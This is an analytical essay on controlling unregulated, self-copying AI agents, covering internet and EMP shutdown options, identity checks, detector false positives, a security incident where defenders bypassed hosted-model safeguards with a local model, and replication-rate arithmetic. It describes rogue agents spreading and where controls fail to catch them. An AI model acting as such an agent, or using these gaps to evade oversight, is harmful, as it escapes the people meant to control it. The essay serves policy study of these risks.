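One way to disable an unregulated agent would be to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, buildings might shield the computers. The explosions could also collapse the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake them for an attack.

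Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If these servers were shut down, most name lookups would still work for about a day because other servers keep copies, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 undersea cables active or planned.

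Vermeer also considers specialised AI tools that would use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, or find and delete the rogue AI. He defines these tools as narrow and having little or no agency, but a program that spreads by itself and evolves is hardly under human direction. A tool-only regime might permit such a program because it is narrow, even though people could lose control of it too.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so it isn't evidence that they would fail. Local measures work while there are few agents and somebody knows where they are, which is a good reason to use the chokepoints early.

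### What these controls cost other people

Identity checks create records that thieves can steal and governments can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and they conclude that identity binding isn't appropriate for every use of agents. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts checks for narrow purposes, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but opposes broad ones. It argues that regulators couldn't distinguish risky security work from routine security work, so companies might avoid both. It favors trying higher penalties, better-funded police and stronger cybersecurity first.

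These objections are strongest against checks on ordinary accounts and weaker against checks on people who rent many chips. Requiring identification from anyone who rents 40 H100s at once would cover groups of about 1,000 small agents but almost no private individuals. However, it would miss the fraudster with one server and anyone who split an order among several companies without being noticed.

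Blocking suspected agents also excludes people. Suppose a website has 10,000 visitors who can't prove who they are, of whom 100 are unregulated agents. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people will block 90 agents and 99 people. The blocked people will often be those who use privacy software, share an internet address with many others or rely on assistive technology. The website could let them in after an identity check, but a refugee or a dissident may be unable or afraid to complete one.

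A third drawback is that these controls give power to the companies that apply them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell AI, so they could use safety as a reason to turn away a competitor's agents. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the related argument that, with closed models, a few dominant providers could capture their regulators and keep out new companies.

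The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that a gatekeeper can obstruct defenders. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* confirms that Hugging Face had stopped it and begun investigating before the two companies made contact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. Brookings identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

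Hugging Face says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The providers could fix part of the problem by approving security teams in advance. But a small company under attack might not have that approval, and the attack could do more damage while the company waits for it.

### Reducing numbers without reaching zero

These controls cannot stop somebody from running one agent at home, but they can make it harder to run many. Suppose each account that an agent uses has a 1% chance of leading investigators to the owner, independently of the others. The chance of discovery is then 63% with 100 accounts and over 99% with 500. The owner could reduce the risk by using stolen identities, but those cost money, and a service that finds one may recognise the rest.

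Agents that copy themselves are a different problem, because closing down a fixed number of them may achieve nothing. If each agent makes b new copies a month on average, and the controls then remove a share d of all copies, their number changes each month by a factor of

(1 + b) × (1 − d)

If each agent makes b copies a month, and companies and police remove a fraction d of all copies each month, the population shrinks only if d is greater than b/(1 + b). When each agent makes one copy a month, they have to remove more than half of all copies. If they remove 60%, the population falls by a fifth each month, and about 7% of it is left after a year. If they remove 40%, it grows ninefold over the same year. Identity checks lower b by making new copies harder to set up, and abuse reports raise d by getting existing copies shut down. These controls don't have to be perfect, but the population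 would still grow if they fell slightly short of the threshold.

Cooperation between cloud companies matters because an agent that loses its server at one can try another. A single large provider that does not vet its customers could undo much of the others' work. Governments have had similar trouble with hosting companies that ignore complaints about spam and malware, and have sometimes seized their servers or persuaded network operators to disconnect them.

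A home user can still run an agent on one graphics card that uses the user's own accounts and sends no more messages than a busy person would. Companies could catch the user through a victim's complaint or a suspicious payment, as they catch human fraudsters now, but probably only after the agent has done some harm.
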